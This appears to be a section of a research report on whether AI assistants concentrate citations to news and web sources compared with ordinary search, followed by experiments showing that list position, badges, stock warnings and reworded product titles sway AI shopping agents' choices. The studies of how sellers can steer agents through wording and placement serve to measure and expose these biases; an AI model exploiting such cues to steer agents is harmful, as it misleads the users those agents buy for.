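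Someone who wants plurality for its own sake needs a standard for how much concentration is too much, but doesn't need to specify the right share for each outlet. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated without specifying how large each firm should be. A regulator could similarly use a threshold as a reason to investigate. It would have to apply the threshold to many answers together, because any single answer that names only two sources would exceed it.

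Another objection is that compulsory variety would make answers worse. How much worse depends on what the assistant has to include. Swapping shoe B for the almost identical C barely affects users, but replacing B with a shoe that scores 0.40 lowers the usefulness of a two-shoe answer by 19%. For a medical question with a well-established answer, a contrary source could do serious harm. Supporters can reply that several reliable sources may support the same correct answer, so variety among sources doesn't require variety among claims. They can also ask for variety over many answers, which lets the assistant choose only good sources each time.

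In a related argument, Google told the CMA that delays to search improvements could worsen results for British users and expose them to more spam and malware, and that strict equal-treatment rules could discourage new features. In response to these concerns, the CMA requires 30 business days' notice of ranking changes that publishers can act on but only 15 for those they can't, and it allows the six-month relief for new features. But it refused to extend that relief automatically to improvements in existing features, because publishers would then have less reason to trust the rules.

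The objection that regulators would be choosing speakers is more serious for news than for products. A government that could order an assistant to cite some newspapers more often could use that power to reward friendly ones. Rules about process reduce this danger. The CMA's ranking duties don't name preferred outlets, and the CMA says that when it discusses a harmful ranking change with Google, it won't question the policy aim behind the change. Supporters of plurality add that a handful of companies, which voters can't remove, already choose the speakers.

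Measures to support rival assistants almost entirely avoid the problem, because no official has to look at an answer. These measures make exposure more plural only if the assistants choose different sources. IPPR's tests suggest that assistants do so to some extent, because Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews often used the BBC while ChatGPT and Gemini never did. But someone who relies on one assistant still gets only that assistant's selection, however many others are available.

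## Are AI answers more concentrated than search results?

The case for keeping people exposed to many sources is strongest if AI assistants send them to fewer sources than search engines do. Audits of what assistants cite seem to disagree about whether this happens, partly because some measure concentration within one answer, some across one assistant's answers, and some across all assistants. If one assistant always cites the same two newspapers and a rival always cites another two, each assistant's citations are concentrated, but citations across the market are less so.

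The evidence so far suggests that each assistant relies heavily on one outlet for news answers. But the largest comparison of AI and ordinary search on the same questions found that AI search was no more concentrated, and in some cases slightly less.

### Within one answer

Zhang, Ye and colleagues put 55,936 queries to six AI search products and to Google and Bing in mid-2025 for *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025). On average, the AI answers cited 4.3 pages from 3.4 sites, while the first page of ordinary results listed 10.3 pages from 7.3 sites. If readers gave every site equal attention, the HHI would be 3,333 for an answer citing three sites and about 1,430 for a results page listing seven.

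The number of links in an AI answer depends heavily on the question. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) compared five AI systems with Google's ordinary results on 4,706 queries in September 2025. Google's AI Overviews had a median of nine links, close to the ten on an ordinary page, but a tenth of them had at least 17. Open questions, such as which jobs AI agents will replace, could get more than 30 links, while a question about a university's motto got two or fewer.

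Overviews may have become longer since then. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) collected overviews for 500 questions in June and July 2026 and found an average of about 17 source references in the English ones. If those were 17 separate sites receiving equal attention, the HHI would be under 600, less than half that of the ordinary page. But Agarwal and Sen found that links inside overviews drew only about 8% of clicks, so a site can be one of 17 in an overview and still get fewer visitors than it would from a mid-page position on an ordinary results page.

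### The evidence from news

The strongest evidence of concentration comes from IPPR, which asked four AI tools 100 news questions in October and November 2025. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that another AI model, Claude, generated the questions, which ranged from politics to celebrities and sport. IPPR counted only links within the text of the answers, not those listed at the bottom.

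| AI tool | Most-cited outlet | Its share of links to news outlets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% |
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% |

On average, each tool's top news outlet received 34% of the tool's links to news outlets, and four times as many links as the next outlet. News outlets received only 40% of all links, so if that proportion held for each tool, the top outlet received about 14% of all links. The result for AI Overviews is less certain than the others because Google produced an overview for only 61 of the 100 questions.

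Nielsen, in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, used IPPR's figures to calculate a concentration score (HHI) for each AI tool, and compared the results with earlier work with Richard Fletcher on how people in the UK reached online news in 2017. All four AI tools were far more concentrated than any of the 2017 routes, including search, social media and going directly to a news site. Nielsen also mentions a French study that used a different method and found scores around 2,000.

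Nielsen warns that the comparison isn't like for like, because most of the 2017 data came from tracking real users and the AI data came from prompts. This is a serious problem because tracking records which outlets people read, whereas IPPR's test records what the tools offered with personalisation switched off. The tracking data therefore includes the variety that arises when one person picks the Daily Mail from a results page and another picks the Guardian. News habits may also have changed in the eight years between the two datasets. If IPPR's 100 questions had gone to ordinary Google search in the same weeks, the BBC might have dominated there too.

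The published shares allow a rough estimate of each tool's HHI. The BBC's 41% alone contributes 1,681 to the HHI for AI Overviews, while the Guardian's 27% contributes 729 to ChatGPT's. If the runner-up on each tool had a quarter of the leader's share, in line with IPPR's average, the HHI would be between about 1,800 and 2,300 for AI Overviews. For ChatGPT it would be between about 800 and 1,200, well below the US merger guidelines' threshold of 1,800.

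The HHI is calculated from shares that add up to 100%, such as the Guardian's 27% of links. IPPR also reports that the Guardian appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, which is higher than its share of links because an answer can cite several outlets. Using 58% by mistake would add 3,364 (58²) to the score instead of 729 (27²).

The causes of this concentration are also unclear. The Guardian's licensing deal with OpenAI may help it, but it also faces no competition from the BBC in ChatGPT. OpenAI told City AM that it respects the BBC's choice to keep its content out (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*). Perplexity often cited the BBC even though the BBC tries to block it. IPPR's test can't separate the effects of licences and blocking from those of ranking.

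A Canadian audit found similar dominance by a public broadcaster, but with web search switched off, so the models could name only outlets they knew from training. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked models from four companies about 2,267 Canadian news stories in February 2026. The models named a Canadian outlet as the source of a claim 761 times in 18,134 answers. CBC News made up 31% of those mentions, and Radio-Canada, the French-language arm of the same broadcaster, accounted for another 12%.

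Grok produced 95% of these mentions, so the result is weak evidence about the other models. More often, models suggested an outlet for the user to check. CBC News got 29% of the 6,845 suggestions, the Globe and Mail 18% and CTV News 17%, and those three shares alone give an HHI of about 1,420. Claude made 71% of the suggestions, usually when it didn't have the answer, and tended to repeat the same short list of national outlets. The Montreal Gazette got one mention as a source and three as a suggestion.

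Bridgman and Owen chose stories that many national outlets had covered and that drew a lot of engagement on social media. This favours large outlets, because a local paper's exclusive would rarely qualify. Their test with web search switched on covered 140 articles and measured whether answers linked to Canadian news sites, not how the links were divided among outlets.

It did suggest one way that outlets doing the original reporting could lose exposure. Models covered the distinctive content of paywalled articles almost as often as that of free ones (64% against 70%), usually by finding the same facts elsewhere. In one manual check, Claude gave details from the Toronto Star's story about a cancelled condominium project but credited Toronto Life, a free magazine that had repeated them. If this is common, free sites that summarise others' work would gain exposure that would otherwise go to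 paywalled newsrooms.

### AI and ordinary search on the same questions

Zhang and colleagues avoid the baseline problem by running the same queries through both kinds of search. The queries were topics trending on Google and X in the United States, related questions suggested by Google, and controversial questions from Quora. The researchers calculated a Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each system's links were divided among websites.

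All six AI products had lower Gini coefficients than Google and Bing, which means they spread links more evenly among the sites they cited. Only Gemini and Grok showed a statistically significant difference from both search engines. ChatGPT differed significantly from Google but not from Bing, while Google's AI Mode, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity did not differ significantly from either.

Gemini and Grok were also the least likely to cite anything, with no links in 38% of Gemini's answers and 82% of Grok's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the low values.

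Suppose an assistant gives ten large sites 5% of its citations each and divides the other half evenly among 1,000 small sites. After 100 citations, each large site has about five and roughly 50 small sites have one each, for a Gini coefficient of 0.33. After 100,000 citations, each large site has 5,000 and every small site has 50, and the coefficient rises to 0.49 even though each site's chance of being cited hasn't changed. The HHI changes less, from about 300 to about 250. To compare Grok with Google fairly, researchers would need to sample the same number of links from each.

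A low Gini coefficient can also hide a dominant source. Zhang and colleagues separately analyzed sites rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that assesses news sources. Wikipedia received 41% of Gemini's citations to those sites, even though Gemini's overall Gini coefficient was significantly lower than Google's. Ordinary search has dominant sources too, with 28% of Bing's links to rated sites going to bing.com.

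In the same study, 37% of all the websites appeared only in AI results, 38% appeared in both AI and ordinary results, and the rest appeared only in ordinary results. These figures may overstate how much AI search widens the range of sites people see, because the study pooled six AI products and compared them with two search engines. Six systems would probably find more sites than two even if each had a narrower range. A person who uses only one AI product may not see more sites.

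Kirsten and colleagues found that AI systems often cite less popular sites than those in ordinary Google results. A list of the million most visited sites included 89% of the sites in ordinary Google results and 81% to 86% of those the AI systems cited. On average, 53% of the sites an AI Overview drew on were missing from the top ten ordinary results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top 100. An AI answer can therefore include a site that ranks too low for most people to find through ordinary search.

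Popularity is different from concentration, though. An assistant that took every tax answer from one accountant's little-known blog would have an unpopular source but completely concentrated citations. Citations could also be popular but widely spread, if an assistant rotated among the world's 500 busiest sites. The findings on popularity also depend on which search engine is the baseline. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the median site cited by Perplexity ranked 1,362nd in popularity, making Perplexity's sources less popular than Google's (median rank 746) but more popular than Bing's (2,412).

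A wider search for sources did not produce broader answers either. Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to list the main concepts relevant to each query and checked how many of them each system covered. Ordinary Google results covered 78% on average, and the AI systems covered between 71% and 78%. The first five ordinary results usually provided most of Google's coverage.

Counting websites can also miss the loss of a whole type of source. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified the sources cited for 300 consumer-electronics queries. Forums and social media supplied 34% of Google's ordinary links, but only 8% of GPT-4o's and 1% of Claude's. Independent media supplied 65% of Claude's links. An answer could cite ten different review sites and score as very diverse on HHI without citing any owners of the product.

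### Comparing scores from different studies

Several other audits measure how assistants divide their citations, and their scores vary widely. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) reports an average Gini coefficient of 0.715, which it describes as highly unequal. *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) converts the HHI into "effective domains", the number of equally cited websites that would produce the same HHI.

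| Audit | Questions | Systems | Concentration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schulte and colleagues | 32 in German, repeated over about 45 days, January to March 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode, Perplexity | Gini from 0.671 (Perplexity) to 0.782 (AI Mode) |
| Li and colleagues | 500, asked once in each language, June and July 2026 | Baidu in Chinese, Google in Chinese and English | Gini of 0.895 for Baidu, 0.500 and 0.462 for Google |
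| Tannenbaum | 15 about AI-visibility software, June 6, 2026 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Google, Perplexity | 43 to 61 effective domains, or an HHI of about 235 to 165 |

None of the three studies includes ordinary search results as a baseline, so they can't show whether AI answers are more concentrated. Their scores also aren't comparable with each other.

One reason is the number and variety of questions. Schulte and colleagues calculated each Gini coefficient from eight questions on a single subject, such as running shoes, and repeated them daily, so the same few sites could accumulate many citations. Li and colleagues asked 500 mostly unrelated questions once, so a site about leopards and a site about pancreatic disease might each appear only once. Google's AI Mode scored 0.782 in Schulte's Swiss audit and Google's AI Overviews scored 0.462 in English in Li's, but the choice of questions could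 explain the entire gap.

Another reason is how sources are counted. Li and colleagues treated Baidu's encyclopedia, question-and-answer site and publishing platform as separate sources. Suppose three such sites have 20% of citations each and 40 independent sites have 1% each. The HHI is 1,240 if the three are counted separately and 3,640 if they are counted as one company, while the Gini coefficient rises only from 0.53 to 0.58. The company-level HHI is more useful for studying whether Baidu favors its own sites, but counting the sites separately might be better for studying which kinds of page it uses.

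How a study counts repeated links also affects its concentration scores. Li and colleagues say they counted each site at most once per overview. Under that rule, no site could account for more than 410 of the 6,154 references in Baidu's 410 overviews, or 6.7%, yet they report 27.1% for the top site. They probably counted some repeats, so the exact scores are doubtful. Baidu still looks much more concentrated than Google, since its references went to only 443 sites while Google's went to more than 2,600 in each language.

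As the earlier shoe example showed, Gini coefficients also depend on whether researchers include suppliers that no answer cited. Audits rarely include them because nobody has a definitive list, so the coefficients they report usually measure inequality only among suppliers that were cited at least once.

The HHI also overstates concentration when the sample is small. Copilot's 44 effective domains look more concentrated than ChatGPT's 61, but Tannenbaum collected only 63 citations from Copilot and 231 from ChatGPT. Copilot would have scored only 63 even if it had never cited the same website twice. A standard correction, which treats citations as independent draws, gives about 139 effective domains for Copilot and 82 for ChatGPT, reversing the order. The correction is rough because citations within an answer aren't independent, but it shows that the original ranking could be due to how much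 each product cites.

### Across assistants

Assistants differ from one another, and from ordinary search, in the sources they cite. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two lists of sources with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. Two lists of ten that share five items contain 15 different items, so their similarity is 5/15, or 0.33.

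Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 queries asking for rankings of products and services, such as the most reliable smartphones. The similarity between the websites an assistant cited and those in Google's top ten averaged 0.04 for GPT-4o, 0.11 for Gemini, 0.13 for Claude and 0.15 for Perplexity. For two lists of ten, a similarity of 0.15 means about two or three sites match. GPT-4o cited none of the sites in Google's top ten for more than half of the queries.

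Tannenbaum compared assistants with each other and found even less agreement. When two assistants answered the same question, they cited no page in common 85% of the time and no website in common 60% of the time. These figures come from only 15 questions about software for measuring AI visibility, which Tannenbaum's company sells. That market has many vendors and a lot of promotional writing, so assistants may have an unusually wide choice of pages. They would probably agree more on questions with an obvious authority, such as a tax office.

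Concentration across the market is lower when assistants favour different outlets. In IPPR's test, the BBC had 41% of news links in AI Overviews and 31% in Perplexity, but none in ChatGPT or Gemini. If the four tools had equal numbers of news readers and showed each reader the same number of links, the BBC's combined share would be 18%. The average top share of 34% therefore describes what users of a single tool see, and overstates any outlet's share across all four.

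The result changes if one assistant is much larger than the others, because the sources it links to then largely determine concentration across the market. If ChatGPT showed 70% of all news links and the other three assistants showed 10% each, the BBC's share would fall to about 7%, while the Guardian would have at least 22% before counting its links in AI Overviews and Perplexity.

### Asking the same question again

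An assistant can also give different answers to the same question. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026. It asked each assistant 200 questions that called for a list, running each question 50 times for each of two countries. Two runs of the same question had different first items 32% of the time.

This result can be converted into a measure of concentration. If an item comes first in a share p of the runs, the chance that two runs both put it first is p². Adding up p² for all the items gives the chance that two runs agree, which equals the HHI divided by 10,000. Two runs agreed 68% of the time on average, so the average HHI for first place was about 6,800, compared with 10,000 for an assistant that always put the same item first. Random variation therefore spreads first place a little, from one item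 to the equivalent of about 1.5 items with equal shares.

Most of the variation seems to come from the assistants, not from changes on the web. Schulte and colleagues found similarities of 0.34 to 0.42 between the sources cited on consecutive days, depending on the subject, and almost the same range, 0.32 to 0.43, when they asked the same question repeatedly within 24 hours. If the lists are equally long, a similarity of 0.35 means that about half of the first day's sources reappear on the second. Schulte and colleagues overstate the turnover by interpreting this figure as 65% of sources changing overnight.

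Ordinary search results change too, though more slowly. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months. The similarity between the old and new links was 0.45 for ordinary Google results and 0.18 for AI Overviews. If the old and new lists were the same length, about 62% of the ordinary links and 31% of the overview links remained.

The substance of an answer can change along with its sources. Kirsten and colleagues asked AI systems yes-or-no factual questions, then repeated them five minutes later. Between 9% and 27% of verdicts changed, depending on the system, even though they had set the randomness setting to zero where they could. AI Overviews first said that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then said that it does.

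An audit that asks each question once records only one of the possible answers. This matters more for claims about a particular supplier than for totals over thousands of questions, where random differences mostly cancel out. Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs to estimate how often an answer mentions a brand, and eight to identify which sources it uses. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight runs almost always identify the item that most often comes first if it has a clear lead. If the top two are within 10 percentage points of each other, eight runs identify the leader only about half the time, and 25 runs only 60% of the time.

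Answers varied more between assistants than between repeated questions to the same assistant. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in every answer. Perplexity never mentioned it and named the same three other sports every time. Someone who repeated the question only on Perplexity would have thought the list reliable, unaware that two other assistants disagreed.

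### Apps and programming interfaces

Many researchers query models through a programming interface because it is easier to automate than the app or website that ordinary users see. Answers from the two can cite sources very differently. Alipour and colleagues found this for Perplexity, and two of the audits above suggest it for Gemini. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash in a browser and got no links in 38% of answers. Kirsten and colleagues used the same model through its programming interface, with Google search available, and got about nine links per query. The two teams asked different questions, so the interface may not explain the whole gap.

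Results can differ even between options within the same programming interface. OpenAI offered one version of GPT-4o that always searched the web and another that decided whether to search. On the same queries, Kirsten and colleagues got about four links on average from the first and fewer than one from the second. Both results may differ from what a ChatGPT user would have seen.

Bridgman and Owen checked this by typing five of their questions into the ChatGPT and Claude websites with search switched off. The answers were three to five times as long as those from the programming interface, but none named a Canadian outlet as the source of a claim. When asked about a strike at Air Canada, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model recommended five Canadian outlets through the programming interface, while the ChatGPT website recommended none. An audit that used only the programming interface would have counted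 five recommendations that a user of the website didn't see. But each was run only once, so the difference could also be ordinary variation between answers.

### A study that would settle the matter

A better study would start with a random sample of questions that people really ask, including enough news questions to analyse separately. Researchers would put each question to the main assistants through their apps and to ordinary Google and Bing, at the same time and from the same places. With 1,000 questions, ten runs each, four assistants and two search engines, they would need to collect 60,000 results. That is feasible, since Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected as many in four days.

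The researchers would then draw the same number of links from each system, so that a product that cites few sources didn't get a misleading score. They would group websites by owner, then repeat the calculation without grouping to see how much the result changed. For each system, they would report the HHI within a typical answer and across all its answers. They would also report a figure for all assistants together, weighted by how many people use each one. If they also wanted a Gini coefficient, they could include every site that appeared in any system's results or in the top 100 ordinary search results, and assign a system zero citations for each site it never cited.

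This would settle whether assistants concentrate exposure, but not whether they concentrate attention. To measure attention, researchers could repeat Agarwal and Sen's browser-extension trial and record which sites people visited as well as how often they clicked. Total clicks aren't enough, because the same overall loss can leave concentration unchanged or increase it. Suppose ten large sites get five visits each and 50 small ones get one each, for an HHI of 300, and overviews then reduce total visits by 40%. If every site loses 40%, the HHI stays at 300. If the large sites lose 20% and the small ones lose 60%, the total loss is the same, but the HHI rises to about 470.

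## Do list order, badges and wording decide what an assistant picks?

List order, badges and wording can change what an assistant picks, especially when the options are close or the user hasn't said what matters to them. In one experiment, researchers estimated that a place in the top row let a seller charge about twice as much without losing sales. In another, a price difference of about 1% outweighed being listed first. Tests on 2026 models suggest that labels still influence them strongly, and that order matters most when an agent gathers information step by step.

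### Separating position from quality

Sales of products at the top of a page reflect both their position and their quality, as do clicks on top search results. Researchers separate the two effects by shuffling the order.

Suppose an agent choosing between two shoes buys shoe A in 70% of trials when A is listed first and in 50% when A is listed second. Coming first raises A's share by 20 percentage points. Averaged over both orders, A gets 60% of the sales, so the agent also prefers A to the other shoe. With more products, researchers randomize the order in every trial. Each product then appears in each position about equally often, so a persistent difference in sales between positions can't come from the products.

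As in Affonso's simulation, favouring the top of a list helps the user when the best products are there and can do harm when sellers have paid for their places.

### Eight products on a page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store called ACES for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. An AI agent sees a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and is told to choose a good one for a typical person who has given no particular requirements.

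The store covers eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, with products copied from Amazon. For each category, the researchers generated 500 random layouts by shuffling the products, assigning "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and low-stock tags at random, and changing the prices, ratings and review counts. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all without extended reasoning, and got between 3,756 and 3,953 usable choices from each.

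They analysed the choices with a conditional logit, a standard economic model of how people pick from a list. It gives each product a score:

U = position + tags + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + product + noise

The position part has one term for the top row, measured against the bottom row, and one for each of the first three columns, measured against the fourth. The product term covers whatever stays the same about a product, such as its brand. Because price enters as a logarithm, a 10% price rise has the same effect on a cheap product as on an expensive one.

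In this model, the agent picks the product with the highest score. The noise is random, so the model predicts probabilities. If V is the score without the noise, the chance of choosing product j is

P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / Σ exp(Vₖ), summed over all eight products.

Adding a number to a product's V multiplies the odds of choosing it over any other product by the exponential of that number. Claude's coefficient for the top row was 1.224, and exp(1.224) is 3.4, so Claude would choose a product in the top row 3.4 times as often as an identical product below it.

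| Change to a product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top row instead of bottom | odds × 3.4 | × 2.8 | × 1.4 |
| "Overall Pick" tag | × 2.9 | × 2.2 | × 6.7 |
| "Sponsored" tag | × 0.87 | × 0.78 | × 0.77 |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | × 1.6 | × 2.3 | × 1.7 |
| Price doubled | × 0.32 | × 0.33 | × 0.22 |

All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the two on the right. If all eight products were identical, an unbiased agent would choose each position 12.5% of the time. The fitted formula predicts that GPT-4.1 would choose the top left product 37% of the time and Claude only 11%. Claude would most often choose the product in the top row and second column, at 27%. A store therefore can't sell any single position as the best one for reaching every agent.

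The bias persisted when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain text list of the same information. Claude's odds of choosing the first item were 7.5 times its odds of choosing the last, and for GPT-4.1 the ratio was 2.9. Gemini was most likely to choose the third item, with twice the odds of the last.

For Claude, the coefficients imply that a seller could charge 113% more in the top row than in the bottom row and sell as often. Moving to the top row adds 1.224 to the score, while the price term subtracts 1.623 times the logarithm of price, so the two cancel when the price rises by a factor of exp(1.224 / 1.623), or 2.13. The same calculation gives 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini. The larger figures rest on little data, since only about 1% of the random price changes more than doubled a price.

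The agents also sometimes failed to choose a clearly better product. In a separate test, the eight products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a lower-rated product in 29% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never did.

### Badges and ad labels

The "Overall Pick" tag would raise a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. The researchers assigned the tag at random, so it carried no information about quality. In a real store it might, and an agent could reasonably trust it, although the store that awards it may also profit from the sale. The ACES coefficients for the tag run from 0.80 to 1.90, so the 1.20 that Affonso assumed for a badge looks reasonable for these models.

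The "Sponsored" tag reduced selection, but advertising can still help a product because an advertiser usually buys a better place along with the label. Moving from the bottom row to the top with a "Sponsored" tag would triple a product's odds of selection with Claude, more than double them with GPT-4.1, and raise them by only 8% with Gemini. In the text-only version, however, the label reduced the odds with GPT-4.1 so much that a sponsored product at the top of the list had about half the odds of an unlabelled one at the bottom.

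### "Ignore position"

Allouah and colleagues then told the agents to ignore a product's position. The top-row advantage fell from 3.5 to 2.8 times the odds for Claude, from 2.9 to 2.7 for GPT-4.1 and from 1.9 to 1.5 for Gemini. The researchers describe Claude's position effects as statistically unchanged, but the drop in its top-row advantage is more than three times the standard error, so the instruction probably helped a little, though most of the bias remained in all three models.

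Telling the agents that the user was price-sensitive had a much larger effect. They became three to six times as responsive to price. Being in the top row was now worth about 11% of the price for Claude and 7% for GPT-4.1, down from about 100% for both, and Gemini slightly favoured the bottom row. The "Overall Pick" tag no longer had a detectable effect on Claude or GPT-4.1. Agents seem to rely more on position and badges when a request is vague, so stating a preference may help a user more than warning the agent about bias.

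Position effects can also change when a model is updated, even if the store stays the same. The researchers first tested a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which slightly favoured the bottom row. When Google replaced it with the official release, the odds for the top row rose from 0.93 to 1.8 times those for the bottom. The office lamp and toilet paper chosen most often also changed. A seller that had adapted its listing to the old model could have lost sales after the update.

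### Rewriting a product's description

Sellers can also change the wording of their listings. For each category, Allouah and colleagues chose a random product from those with some sales. They gave GPT-4.1 a screenshot of the page, the product's features and its rivals' sales, and asked it for a better title with no invented features. They then ran the same 200 shuffled layouts with the old title and the new one.

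The new titles raised the product's share of sales by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but about a quarter produced large gains. One rewrite called a desk pad "large" and moved the existing mentions of its non-slip and waterproof features nearer the front of the title. The pad's share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, 5.3 with Claude and 2.0 with Gemini, though the Gemini gain could be due to chance.

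The desk pad gained at its rivals' expense, although the products' quality hadn't changed. But a clearer title can help an agent notice features that matter, and this experiment can't separate that benefit from a preference for certain phrasing. It also let only one seller rewrite its title. If all eight did so, many of the gains might cancel out.

### What a phrase is worth in money

ACES inferred how large a price difference a badge or position was worth from a formula fitted to all the choices. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this kind of value directly. They showed a model two products with matching specifications, ratings and prices, and added one sentence, the cue, to one product's description. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's. The cue's "price-equivalent" is the increase at which the model chooses that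 product only half the time.

For each cue, the researchers used six pairs of products, eight price levels and 24 repetitions, or 1,152 trials. The cued product came first in exactly half of them, and each product in a pair carried the cue equally often. The full audit had 113,472 trials with seven models, on headphones and coffee machines. GPT-4o, which took the widest range of tests, gave these results for headphones:

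| Sentence added to one product | Chosen at equal price | Worth, as a share of price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| A neutral sentence about a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | 21.4% |

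When prices are equal, the assistant almost always picks the product with any one of the five sentences. The choice rate can't show which sentences are stronger because it can't go above 100%. Measured in money, the low-stock warning is worth about $2 on a $130 pair of headphones, and the strongest best-seller claim is worth about $28.

Even adding the sentence about the serial number to a product's description led GPT-4o to choose that product in 99% of trials when prices were equal. When two products were otherwise the same, it chose the one with more text, but a small discount on the other product reversed the choice.

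Paying more for a best-seller isn't necessarily irrational, since popularity can be evidence of quality. But GPT-4o would also accept a 22.3% higher price for a listing that said "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than for one that said "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", though both give the same information. Restating "25% of shoppers" as "1 in 4 shoppers" had no effect, and a recommendation from "audio experts" raised the price it would accept for a coffee machine by only 1.9%.

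Other models reacted differently. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the experts' recommendation was worth 1.6%, and the low-stock warning made the model less likely to choose the product, which it picked only 19% of the time at equal price. A price-equivalent depends on the model's sensitivity to price as well as the effect of the wording, so comparing models this way requires caution. Amazon's Nova Micro, for example, still chose products with strong best-seller claims at more than double the price, but it barely reacted to price even without a cue.

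The percentages are rough because each category had only six pairs of products. For the claim of 10,000 customers, results for individual product pairs in the headphones category ranged from 10% to more than 26%. Rewording the question to the model changed some values by up to 8 points. The ranking of weak and strong best-seller claims was more stable.

### How a 50% choice rate can hide total bias

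Suppose an agent always takes the first option. The cued product comes first in half the trials, so the agent chooses it 50% of the time, about as often as an agent that tosses a coin. From the total alone, both agents would seem indifferent to the cue and unbiased. When the trials are split by order, the first agent chooses the cued product every time it comes first and never when it comes second, while the coin-tosser chooses it about half the time in either position.

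Buecheler and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option in about 97% of trials. For most cues, it chose the option with the cue close to 50% of the time.

GPT-4o chose the first option in 56.3% of its 14,976 headphone trials, although in most of them a cue or a price difference also separated the products. If position decided some trials, always in favour of the first option, and had no influence on the rest, it would have decided 12.6% of them, because the first option would win all of those and half of the remaining 87.4%. In conditions with weak cues, the first option won about 65% of the time, which by the same calculation would mean that position decided about 30% of those trials.

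When the two products were identical, including in price, every model chose the first one listed almost every time. A small price difference was usually enough to outweigh this advantage. Being listed first was worth 1.0% of the price with GPT-4o, 1.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.2% with Llama 3.3 70B. It was worth 14% with GPT-4o mini, and over 80% with the two models that hardly responded to price.

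For the models that did respond to price, these values are far below the 91% and 113% from ACES for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models differ, but the difference in task probably matters more. In ACES, the agent had to weigh eight products that differed in brand, price, rating and reviews, with no stated preference. In the price-equivalent audit, it could see that one of two identical products cost less. Most real shopping falls between these two cases. The five shoes in the earlier example are nearly tied, so list order could easily decide which two an assistant names.

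Models differ in which position they favour. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 runs in which older models chose between two texts. GPT-3.5 took the second of two film summaries nine times in ten, while Llama 3.1 70B took the first of two product descriptions 92% of the time. A preference for the label "A" does not always explain the bias. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen vision model picked the first of several images in 52% of calls even when the images were labelled with meaningless two-character codes, compared with the 28% expected without a bias.

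One defence is to ask the question with the options in several orders and accept only the answers that agree. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, measures a model's preferences only after the model passes a check for order effects.

### Do newer models still have these biases?

The models tested in ACES date from 2025, and GPT-4o is older. Newer models don't always do better. In the ACES test where one product was rated slightly higher, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose wrongly in 7% of trials, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, did so in 29%.

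The largest test of 2026 models covers labels and defaults, not list order. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents to a simulated grocery store to choose between two products in each of six categories. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. In some runs the store preselected one product, and in others it labelled one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product was preselected or labelled, so an agent that ignored the default or label would choose that product 50% of the time.

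| What the store did | Chosen without reasoning | Chosen with high reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 49% |
| Selected the product in advance | 92% | 86% |
| Added the satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

More reasoning made agents less likely to keep the default. The clearest case was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which kept it 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it. However, reasoning slightly strengthened the effect of the label, perhaps because agents can use a satisfaction claim as evidence when they reason.

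The agents had no instructions about what the user liked, so choosing the product with happier customers was sensible if the label was true. The rates of 96% and 98% show that the label decides the choice between similar products, but they are too close to 100% to show whether an agent would pay 2% or 20% more for the labeled one. A price-equivalent would measure that difference.

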